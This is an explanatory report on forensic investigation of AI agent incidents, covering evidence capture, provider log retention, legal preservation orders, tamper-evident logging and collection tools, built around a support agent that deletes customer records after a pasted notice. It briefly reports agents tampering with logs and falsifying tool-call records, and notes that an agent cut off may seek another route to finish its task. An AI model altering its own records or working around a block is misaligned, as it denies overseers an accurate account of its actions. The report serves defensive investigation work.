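Cutting the harness's connection to the model provider also stops new calls, but suspending the process is better. The harness treats a failed call as an error and may retry, switch to another model or close the session, all of which change the records. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine can trigger a "deadman switch" that an intruder has set to wipe evidence. A hosting platform can also destroy evidence if it automatically replaces containers that stop responding.

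Starting a harness to check its version can trigger its clean-up routines. AgentDFIR, an open-source tool for collecting evidence from AI agents, never runs the programs under investigation, even to check their versions. With OpenClaw, the investigator can instead read the configuration file, which records the version that last changed it, and the session index, which records the model. If someone switched models partway through a session, the transcript has an entry for the switch.

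AgentDFIR also computes each hash while it copies the file and checks for files that change during the copy. That check matters if nobody could suspend the agent, because a transcript copied during a write may end in a partial record, which an analyst could later mistake for tampering.

### Container checkpoints in Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes, which is open-source software, to manage containers across groups of machines. Since 2022 it has had a forensic checkpoint function, which lets an investigator examine a copy of a container elsewhere. The stated purpose was to avoid alerting a human attacker, who might notice someone inspecting the live container (Kubernetes, 2022).

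Kubernetes can save a copy of a container's state, called a checkpoint. According to its *Kubelet Checkpoint API*, this function is in beta and on by default. When an administrator requests a checkpoint of a container, Kubernetes writes an archive to the disk of the machine running it. The archive typically holds all the memory of every process in the container. CRIU's *Kubernetes* page explains that investigators can then use a tool called checkpointctl to examine the saved memory, open files and network connections. They can also move the archive to another computer that supports it and restart the container from the point at which it was copied.

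The container runtime, the lower-level software that runs the containers, must also support checkpoints, or the request fails. The more memory a container uses, the longer the copy takes. The archive may contain passwords and encryption keys, so it needs tighter access controls than an ordinary log. Writing a large archive to the affected machine can also overwrite deleted files that an investigator might have recovered, so it is better to copy the disk first if the container can stay frozen that long.

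An agent's harness and sandbox may be separate containers in one pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. Checkpointing them one after the other captures them at slightly different moments. In version 1.37, released on 26 August 2026, Kubernetes (2026) added checkpoints of whole pods as an alpha feature, the earliest stage of release. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026), limits this first version to restarting slow programs quickly and recovering from failures. The first version does not cover graphics processors or shared storage volumes, and an administrator can restore the pod only on the same machine. For now, the older container checkpoint is more useful for an investigation, particularly when the evidence has to go to a separate laboratory.

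The pod checkpoint freezes the containers while it makes the copy and then lets them run again. The agent will carry on from where it was unless someone has already cut off its credentials and its access to the model. The freeze is also risky because other parts of Kubernetes may detect that the pod is unresponsive and delete it. The design document recommends keeping the freeze short.

### When the agent is still doing damage

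Suppose the retailer's agent deletes records in batches of 50, one batch every two seconds, and someone notices with 3,000 records still to go. If copying the harness's memory takes two minutes and the agent keeps working, it will have deleted all 3,000 by the time the copy finishes. Killing the harness would save most of the records but destroy its memory, including any output it had not yet saved.

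Suspending the harness avoids most of this conflict, since a suspended process sends no more commands and keeps its memory. But it doesn't stop a command the agent has already sent. If the agent had sent a single command to delete all 3,000 records, the database would keep executing it. Someone would have to cancel the command in the database and disable the service account. Suspension can also interrupt a model call in progress. The connection will probably have timed out by the time anyone resumes the harness, and the only copy of the model's reply may be with the provider.

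If nobody on duty has the access or knowledge to suspend the process, disabling the service account is usually the best first move, because it stops the deletions and leaves the agent's memory intact. However, the agent keeps running and receives an error. It may retry, look for another way to finish the task, or write a note about the failure to its memory file. Responders should record the exact time of the change so that analysts can separate what the agent did on its own from what it did in response to the change.

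If the agent has other credentials or is damaging several systems, responders may have to kill it. How much evidence they lose depends on the harness. OpenClaw saves its transcripts to disk, so the main losses would be the assembled context, any unsaved output and whatever was running in the sandbox. With AutoGen as Walker and colleagues tested it, the conversation itself could be lost. In either case, responders should protect the customers' data first, because evidence may explain how customer records disappeared but can't restore them. They should write down what was running when they killed the agent, and shouldn't restart the harness until they have copied its files.

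### Why questioning the agent changes the evidence

Asking an OpenClaw agent in its chat window why it did something adds a message to the transcript under the role of user, next to the messages under investigation. The question may also prompt the agent to run more tool calls, which can change files in the sandbox. If the agent saves a memory in response, it changes the files that will shape later sessions. A long exchange can also fill the context window and trigger compaction, which replaces the text the investigator was asking about.

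The agent's explanation of the deletion is weaker evidence than it appears. The model has no private memory of the deletion, so it generates an explanation that fits whatever is in its context now, including the question. If the investigator asks whether the pasted notice caused the deletion, the answer will probably mention the notice even if it played no part. AgentDFIR labels an action "reported" when the only evidence is the agent's own account, "observed" when there is a record of the tool call, and "corroborated" when there is also an independent record from the affected system.

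An agent's answers can still provide leads, such as a file that nobody had thought to copy. It is safer to finish the capture first and then question a copy of the agent, restored from a checkpoint on an isolated machine with no working credentials. If the copy needs a hosted model, the investigator has to allow that one connection, and the provider may have changed the model since the incident. The investigator should record the session in the case file as an experiment, with its own transcript, so that nobody later confuses the copy's messages with the original evidence.

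## How can evidence held by a model provider be preserved?

Suspending the harness does not preserve evidence on the model provider's machines. The provider usually deletes that evidence on a schedule, often after 30 days, and the customer can copy only some of it, so an investigator needs to find out quickly what the provider holds and when it will be deleted.

### What only the provider may hold

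Only the provider can show the request as the model received it, because its server assembles the final prompt and may add instructions.

The provider may also have the model's full reasoning, while customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often get only a summary and an encrypted copy. Engineers might strip the encrypted text from a transcript to save space, but investigators should keep it, because it may be the only copy of the reasoning if the provider stored nothing. They would still need the provider to decrypt it, and the provider may have replaced the key since.

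Many providers run safety classifiers, programs that detect misuse in prompts and replies. If a classifier flagged the notice pasted into the retailer's ticket, its score would be evidence recorded before anyone knew about the damage. A low score would prove little, since a classifier built to catch malware requests may well miss a notice about idle accounts.

The provider also knows which version of the model answered and with what settings. The session index that Gruber and Hilgert found in OpenClaw shows only which model the harness was configured to request, and the provider may have run a newer version under the same name. The provider also has the weights, and nobody can rerun the model without them.

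### How long providers keep it

| Product | How long the provider keeps prompts and replies | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As the customer's administrator decides; up to 30 days after deletion | June 2025 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store data until someone deletes it | November 2026 |
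| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Undated |
| Claude for businesses | Until someone deletes them, then up to 30 days | Undated |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user has turned activity-saving off | May 2026 |
| Gemini, work or school | As the organisation's administrator decides | Undated |
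| Gemini API | 55 days | February 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Most Google models: only flagged prompts, up to 90 days; models classed as "Advanced AI": everything, up to 30 days | November 2026 |

The consumer terms come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google lets administrators set the retention period for work and school accounts.

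Providers keep suspicious material longest. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps flagged prompts and replies for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI includes classifier results in its API logs and can keep the logs beyond 30 days to protect its services or other people from harm. This longer retention doesn't help with incidents like the retailer's, where a damaging session can look like routine customer support and never be flagged.

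A provider can keep data for different periods depending on how the customer reaches the model. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists a 55-day retention period for everything sent through the Gemini API. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only if a classifier flags them, and by default it doesn't log flagged prompts from customers with a negotiated master agreement.

Companies can also rent one provider's model through another's cloud, which changes who holds the evidence. When a customer uses an OpenAI model on Google Cloud, Google stores the logs, so a preservation letter to OpenAI could go to the wrong company. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires Google Cloud customers to share the data with it as well, so the investigator may need to write to both Google and Anthropic.

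Customers can copy some of this material themselves. OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and the customer can fetch it by its identifier. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can download compliance logs, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days and cannot recover after deletion. The Gemini API has a separate log that belongs to the customer. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is on by default for projects created since 26 October 2026. Its entries last at most 55 days unless they are saved to a dataset, where they have no set expiry.

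### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store the customer's prompts and replies once it has answered. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it leaves the provider with almost nothing to give an investigator, even under a court order.

The contracts have exceptions, though. OpenAI can still keep data for features that need storage, and it retains images that may show child sexual abuse. It may also hold encrypted intermediate results from processing a prompt for up to 24 hours. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it may withdraw particular models from a customer's arrangement after notifying the customer.

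Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for 30 days for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone tries hundreds of variations of one prompt. Anthropic records every human access to this data in a log that its reviewers cannot alter. An investigator could use that log to support the chain of custody.

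Some customers may wrongly believe that they have zero retention. A zero-retention contract with OpenAI does not cover OpenAI's models on Google Cloud, where the customer needs separate approval. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* adds that turning off storage in individual requests does not enable zero retention. An investigator should therefore ask what the provider has kept, even if the customer is sure it kept nothing.

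When zero retention applies to an OpenAI model on Google Cloud, Google still records billing and performance data, including counts of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. These counts can help check a reconstruction of the model's context. If the retailer's investigator rebuilds the context at 6,100 tokens and Google recorded 6,850, the reconstruction is missing something. A matching count wouldn't prove that the wording was right.

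### Who can make a provider keep its logs?

The retailer's first step is to write to the provider, identifying the account, the request identifiers and the exact period, and ask it to suspend deletion. The provider may well agree, but a letter from a private company doesn't usually create a legal duty for a provider that isn't involved in the dispute. A company attacked by someone else's agent is in a worse position, because it has no contract with the provider and may not know which provider to ask.

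| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | Anyone, though a customer has the best chance | The same day, if the provider agrees |
| Legal hold | Parties to an actual or expected US lawsuit | The duty starts once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable |
| Court preservation order | A party to a lawsuit | Days in an emergency, often months |
| US preservation request | Federal, state and local authorities | On receipt |
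| European Preservation Order | Judges, courts and prosecutors; police with their approval | "Without undue delay" |

A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting material that may be needed in litigation or an investigation. In a US lawsuit, each side has to find the relevant systems and switch off automatic deletion. If the retailer may sue the provider, it should say so in its letter, which would make it harder for the provider to argue that it didn't expect a lawsuit. The retailer also has to preserve its own records if its customers might sue.

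Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a party loses electronic evidence. A federal court works through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace from another source?
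4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court can order measures to repair the harm, but no more than that.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then can the court presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

A provider will usually face no penalty for losing logs if it deleted them on its normal schedule before anyone mentioned a lawsuit, or if the retailer's transcript can replace them.

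The authorities can get records preserved faster. Under section 2703(f) of the US Stored Communications Act, an agency can require a communications or computing provider to preserve the records it already has, without going to a judge first. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, while the agency obtains the warrant or other legal process it needs to see them. The law predates hosted models, but its definition of remote computing includes processing services offered to the public, which probably covers a model API. The retailer can't send such a request itself, so it has to persuade the police that the pasted notice may have been a crime.

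The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, allows authorities in one member state to send a preservation order directly to a provider's designated office or representative in another. These orders are available only in criminal proceedings, though a suspect's lawyer can also ask the authorities to issue one. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, and the authority can add 30 more. Once the authority confirms that it has requested the data, the provider must keep it for as long as the request requires. A separate production order gives the provider ten days to hand data over, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers data-processing services only when storage is a defining part of the service. A chat product with saved history fits that description better than an API that only returns answers, so lawyers may dispute whether the regulation covers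 agents.

Neither of these tools can recover logs that the provider deleted before the request arrived.

### The New York Times order

The best-known dispute over a provider's logs began when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles. Other publishers joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. At a hearing on 22 January, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to make OpenAI keep all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws in many countries.

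By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep those chats without an order. Wang's (2025) order of 13 May in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* made the company preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. The order came 111 days after the hearing, nearly four times as long as OpenAI normally keeps API logs before deleting them.

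According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and most API customers, but not Enterprise accounts, Edu accounts or customers with zero retention. OpenAI was therefore storing ordinary API traffic, including traffic from agents, that it would normally have deleted. Investigators of unrelated incidents couldn't use this data, because OpenAI limited access to a small legal and security team.

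OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. In its formal objection of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), it called the order sweeping and unprecedented and said it disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. This is a serious objection, since people had deleted chats expecting them to be gone within 30 days, and almost none of them had anything to do with the lawsuit. Wang had already refused to reconsider the order on 16 May, and District Judge Sidney Stein also refused on 26 June, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. If so, the remaining chats would give a misleading picture. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news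 outlets* (2025) describes the order as an effort to find out whether that was true.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended by agreement OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites. OpenAI says the stored data runs from April to September 2025. The preservation order dates from May, so the April chats were presumably still awaiting deletion then.

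The publishers then sought older logs. In November 2025, OpenAI was fighting an order to hand over 20 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. OpenAI had offered to search for chats involving the publishers instead. Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which predate its filter against reproducing protected text, but deferred a decision on sanctions.

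On 9 July 2026 the publishers again asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their claims that OpenAI deleted chat logs and for two years concealed tools that could search them. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). By then the Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, a sum few victims of an agent incident could afford.

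### When the model itself disappears

A provider can preserve every log of an incident and still retire the model involved. After that, nobody outside the company can test how the model responds to the retailer's ticket. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a released model. OpenAI gave three months' notice before it removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. These notice periods are meant to give customers time to move their software to another model, and an investigation can easily take longer.

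A model can also change without being retired. Many customers use an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. On 27 June 2023, for example, OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4" to a new version, and software using that name switched with no change to its code. OpenAI had announced the move, but the customer's configuration would not show it. A dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" is safer. A harness that saves the provider's complete replies will often have a record of the exact version that answered.

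Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights prevents the permanent loss of a model, but it doesn't give an investigator the right to run it. Wijk and colleagues faced the same limit with OpenAI's locked research model.

To repeat the retailer's session, someone would need the model's weights, compatible serving software, the original settings and any instructions that the provider added. A provider is unlikely to give all of that to an outsider, but it could run an agreed set of prompts on the old model and return the complete outputs, ideally with an outside observer present. The investigator should ask for this before the model is retired.

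### An incident found on day 34

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the 4,100 records on 6 October 2026, and the provider deletes its API logs after 30 days. The records all belong to customers who rarely order anything, so nobody notices the loss until 9 November, four days after the provider deleted the session's logs.

The retailer should still write to the provider that day. The provider may still have the session data if a classifier flagged the session, another legal hold covers it, or a storage feature kept a copy. Usage records could at least confirm when the calls took place. The retailer should also try to fetch the stored responses itself, in case the provider keeps them slightly longer than it has to.

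The provider still has records of the agent's calls from 10 October onwards, but the oldest will disappear within a day. These records don't cover 6 October, but if the retailer hasn't changed its harness since then, they can show how the provider arranges the prompt and which version of the model has been answering. The retailer should ask the provider to keep all the records, and should itself download what it can.

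Suppose the provider also announced on 15 October that it would retire the model in 60 days. The retailer then has until 14 December, five weeks away, to run tests or ask the provider to run them.

Under the Gemini API's 55-day retention period, the original logs would last until 30 November, leaving three weeks to get a preservation request to Google. Under the 30-day period, they would already be gone, and the investigator would have to rely on the database log and the session transcript. These can still show what the agent deleted, but the report would have to describe the prompt as a reconstruction.

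## How can an investigator show that agent records are complete and unaltered?

Without the provider's logs, the retailer's case rests largely on a transcript that the retailer's own harness wrote. A customer's lawyer could ask why anyone should trust it. The investigator has three separate claims to defend:

- The transcript was true and complete when the harness wrote it.
- Nobody changed it before the investigator collected it.
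- Nobody has changed it since.

Hashing the file at collection supports only the claim that nobody has changed it since. If an engineer edited the transcript at 15:20 and the investigator copied it at 15:52, the original and the copy will match because both contain the edit. A report that describes the transcript as "hash-verified" can easily mislead readers into thinking that the hash supports all three claims.

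### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice in forensic tools, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and the function is designed so that finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. Computing a hash requires no password or key, so anyone who can replace both a file and the hash stored beside it can make them match. The investigator should therefore store the hash separately from the file, or send it to the other side's lawyers on the day of collection.

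To protect records before anyone collects them, logging software can link them in a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record(i))

H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the current record and the previous hash, and so on every record before it. The chain for the support agent's three tool calls might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

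| i | record(i) | Input to H | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the ticket | 0000 and record 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Searches the accounts | 7c1e and record 2 | b205 |
| 3 | Deletes 4,100 records | b205 and record 3 | 49fa |

If someone changes record 2, its hash no longer matches b205, so the check fails there. If they then replace b205 with the new hash, the check fails at record 3, whose hash was computed from the old value. Removing record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3's hash was not computed from 7c1e. The check exposes inserted or moved records too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, adds a sequence number to each record, so its check can report whether a record is missing or has changed.

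A hash chain does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. They can change record 2 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass. Deleting records from the end is even easier. Without record 3, the first two still form a valid chain, in which the agent appears to search the accounts and do nothing more.

An investigator can detect both kinds of tampering if someone else holds the latest hash and the number of records. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that chains an agent's actions in this way, and recommends that an outside witness, whom the operator doesn't control, store both values at intervals. Records added since the witness last stored them are still unprotected. If the witness stored the values at 14:00 and 15:00, someone could remove the record of the 14:03 deletion at 14:20 undetected.

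Halo-record also hashes the arguments of each tool call and keeps only a redacted summary. That protects customers' data, but the retailer's investigator might not be able to read the exact delete command, which is the best evidence of whether the agent followed the pasted notice.

A secret key can make a chain harder to forge. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log in which the software uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry. After each entry, the software hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and can't compute the earlier keys from it. A trusted machine that holds the starting key can check every entry.

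Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect log entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it records. Their design works best when the log was reliable for a long time before the intrusion. An agent's log may have no such period, because the agent may have been able to write to it since its first action.

### Merkle trees, timestamps and write-once storage

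Checking a long chain means reading all of it. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an investigator can check one record without reading the others. In a four-record example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then combines and hashes those two results to get a single head hash. To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the investigator needs only record 3, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. Anyone can compute the head hash from these and compare it with a copy stored earlier. The retailer could use this method to prove to a court that one session's records belong to the log without disclosing other customers' tickets.

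For a log of 80 million events, the tree in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, where an ordinary chain might need 800 megabytes. The tree can also show that today's log extends yesterday's, which exposes an operator who has gone back and rewritten part of the history. But somebody has to request the proofs, and Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected in a log that nobody audits. A dishonest operator might also show different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving agent sessions, counters this by having several independent witnesses sign each head hash.

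An investigator can get a trusted timestamp by sending a hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file, at least until a set date. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only detect a deletion, and that preventing one requires a physical medium such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

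| Mechanism | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash taken at collection | The copy hasn't changed since | Everything before collection |
| Hash chain alone | Nobody made a partial edit | A full rewrite or a missing end |
| Chain or tree, with its latest hash held elsewhere | Nobody has changed records made before that hash | Later records |
| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by that time | When the event itself happened |
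| Write-once storage | Nobody changed the file after it arrived | Changes made before it arrived |

None of these mechanisms shows that a record was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness wrote every record it should have. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which adds a blockchain to the chain and the tree, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### When the agent can write to its own records

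An agent may be able to alter its records without first breaking into a computer, as an intruder usually must, because it often runs commands under the same user account as the harness that stores its transcript. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and some of their transcripts contained falsified tool-call records.

The harness itself can also write a false record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the records had not changed since aider wrote them.

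Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record still looks complete and orderly. In one set of 28 runs, the harness rejected replies in 19, for this reason or one other.

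Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal alterations either. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and gave each copy to three human readers. By majority vote, the readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no analysis of an agent's own log can establish that the log is complete. The retailer's agent might have sent one delete command on Tuesday, or it might have sent two, with the harness recording only one. The log would be identical in both cases, including every hash and signature, so a test that reads only the log would give the same answer and could not establish that the agent sent only one command.

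To tell the two days apart, the investigator needs a record that would differ between them. A separate component has to write this record as events happen, using credentials that neither the agent nor the harness has. Every action also has to pass through that component, because an agent that can bypass it can keep actions out of the record.

Dai and colleagues built a logging component that they call a second writer. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, and separately logs every process the agent starts and every file that changes. In the strictest test, the only way out of each run's network was through the logging component. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

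The second writer needs both the model traffic log and the process log because the harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the model traffic log contained the same false result as the transcript. The process log contained the test program's real exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

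For the retailer, a proxy between the harness and the model provider could log the model traffic, and the database's audit log could record the deletions. The service account must not be able to edit either log, and it would help if a different team ran them. If customers suspect the retailer itself, logs on its own machines can't rule out tampering. The provider's copy is more useful because the retailer can't change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly.

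### Comparing the copies

Investigators should compare the transcript and the independent log in both directions. They can find events missing from the transcript by looking there for each event in the log, much as financial auditors take a customer's confirmation of a payment and look for it in the company's books. They can find entries that someone may have invented or changed by checking each transcript entry against the log.

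In a test by Dai and colleagues, with all the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also found real gaps in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test, using only the exceptions named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mainly because a run's last tool result is never sent back to the model and so doesn't appear in the model traffic. An investigator has to learn how the harness produces such mismatches before treating one as tampering.

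A delete call at the retailer should appear in the provider's copy of the model's reply, in the transcript and in the database log. The tool-call identifier can link the first two sources. Each pattern of missing entries suggests different explanations:

| Provider's copy | Transcript | Database log | Explanations to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete call | Nothing | Deletion | The harness failed to record the call, or someone removed the entry |
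| Delete call | Nothing | Nothing | The harness refused the call and recorded neither the call nor the refusal |
| Nothing | Delete call | Deletion | Someone altered the transcript, or the provider's copy is incomplete |
| Nothing | Nothing | Deletion | A person, another program or a script the agent left running used the service account |
| Delete call | Delete call | Nothing | The command failed, or the database log has a gap |

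Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a signed agent log contains three emails but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log might be missing an entry, or a person might have sent the email from the same account. The gateway recorded only the shared account, so the correct finding is that the source can't yet be determined. Zhao wants auditors to report this finding and name the record that would have settled the question, in this case an identifier for the program that sent the email.

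A missing entry is evidence only if the log that should contain it is complete for that period. If the database log lost the hour around 14:03 in a storage migration, an investigator can't conclude anything from the lack of an entry at that time. The same caution applies to monitoring traces, because the software may lose or deliberately skip some spans. The July 2026 completeness estimate had a similar limit.

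Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the retailer claims that a person approved every deletion, one deletion without a matching entry in a complete approval log disproves the claim. To support the claim, the retailer would need a log that captured every deletion and an approval for each.

### A custody record for one session

A custody record for an agent session needs more than a file name and a hash, because the same transcript can mean different things under another version of the harness or another set of instructions. The record for the retailer's transcript might look like this, with invented details and all times in UTC:

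| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and item | Case 2026-041, item 3: session transcript |
| Identifiers | Session 7f3a, run 0c92, tool calls tc-116 to tc-118, provider requests req-551 to req-554 |
| Machine | support-host-2, clock 1.4 seconds fast |
| Harness | Version 4.2.1, according to its package file |
| Model | The harness requested "support-model"; the provider's replies name "support-model-2026-07-14" |
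| System prompt | SHA-256 5d0c…; full text in item 5, a reconstruction from configuration files |
| Source file | Full path, 212,408 bytes, last change at 14:03:31 |
| Export method | Copy from a snapshot of the suspended virtual machine; tool name, version and exact command |
| Hashes | SHA-256 e81b… for both the original and the copy |
| Collection | 6 October 2026, 15:52, by A. Osei; R. Lind observed |
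| Authority | Written approval from the head of security, 15:31 |
| Handovers | 17:30, Osei to the evidence store, drive 12; 7 October, 09:15, store to M. Costa, working copy only |
| Known gaps | No runtime logs from before 13:40; provider's copy not yet received |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model received. The investigator needs to keep both its text and its hash, because people can use the hash to check whether two sessions ran under exactly the same instructions but can't recover the text from it. The record also has to state whether the investigator hashed a logged copy or a reconstruction, since one wrong space in a reconstruction changes the hash completely.

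A harness's export button may leave out reasoning or tool calls that are in the file on disk, and using it means running the software under investigation. If an export is the only option, as it often is with a hosted product, the investigator should record the export settings and the account used to request it.

Someone who controls the evidence store could alter the custody record along with the transcript. Sending a hash of the custody record to an outside party after each handover makes such tampering much harder.

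### What the collection tools gather

AgentDFIR copies the files that agents leave on a computer, including their transcripts and configuration. It can interpret the records of twelve products, among them Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. It puts the original files in a package with hash-chained logs of the collection and of later custody, and it notes every file it failed to copy. These features help an investigator show that nobody has changed the evidence since collection, but not that the transcript was accurate when the tool found it.

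AgentDFIR can compare an agent's tool calls with the operating system's records of processes and connections, and mark an action as "contradicted" if those records show that it didn't happen. Investigators should check how much the system was recording before relying on this label, because a missing entry may only mean that the relevant log wasn't switched on.

AgentTrace is a separate project that analyses existing records instead of collecting them from a machine. It accepts seven kinds of record, including monitoring traces, document-retrieval logs, login permissions and outgoing network traffic. It verifies hash chains, looks for gaps in sequence and time, and can check a log against numbers held by an outside witness. It is only at version 0.1.0. Its download files on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, are confusingly named "agentdfir", so a custody record should include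 the tool's source and hash as well as its name.

A third tool, TRACE, collects evidence from a wider range of AI software, including programs that run models locally. It skips some files to keep the results readable, including automated backups, so it could miss an agent's earlier settings. It also produces a file called a chain of custody, but the sample in its documentation is an inventory with no field for who collected the evidence or who received it. The investigator would have to add the people and the handovers.

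The documentation for the three projects cites no test by an outside laboratory. AgentTrace runs all its tests on synthetic data, and AgentDFIR can generate synthetic incidents for training and testing. Tests on synthetic data can show that a tool finds what its developers planted, but real transcripts may have formats and faults that the developers didn't expect.

An investigator can do some of the validation before an incident, for example by running the organisation's own agent through known actions, extracting the records with the collection tool, and comparing the output with the original files. Zhao proposes a tougher test for the claim-checking method, which would also suit collection tools. The tester starts with complete records that contain known violations, deletes some entries, signs the shortened log again, and counts how often the result is correct, a false accusation or rightly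 undecided. Zhao has not yet run this test. Until someone runs it on the collection tools, they are reasonable for copying and sorting files, but an investigator should check any important finding by hand against the original record.

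## Are observability traces forensically sound?

Many companies run agents in short-lived containers, and deleting a container also deletes its session transcript unless someone saved a copy elsewhere. The monitoring data often survives because observability software sends it to another machine within seconds. Developers install this software to find slow or failing requests and to track costs. Its main record is the trace, which covers one request and consists of timed steps called spans.

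*Traccia* (2026) presents a governance platform built on observability traces and treats them as the factual basis for compliance checks. An investigator has to examine the traces more critically, starting with what the developers chose to record and how much of it was lost in transit.

### The support agent's trace

Much of this software follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Suppose the retailer has lost its transcript and has only an OpenTelemetry trace of the session. With invented times and token counts, and the layout used in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), it might look like this:

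```
Span                              Start     Length  Input tokens
invoke_agent support-agent        14:02:38   53 s
├── chat support-model            14:02:38    4 s   2,900
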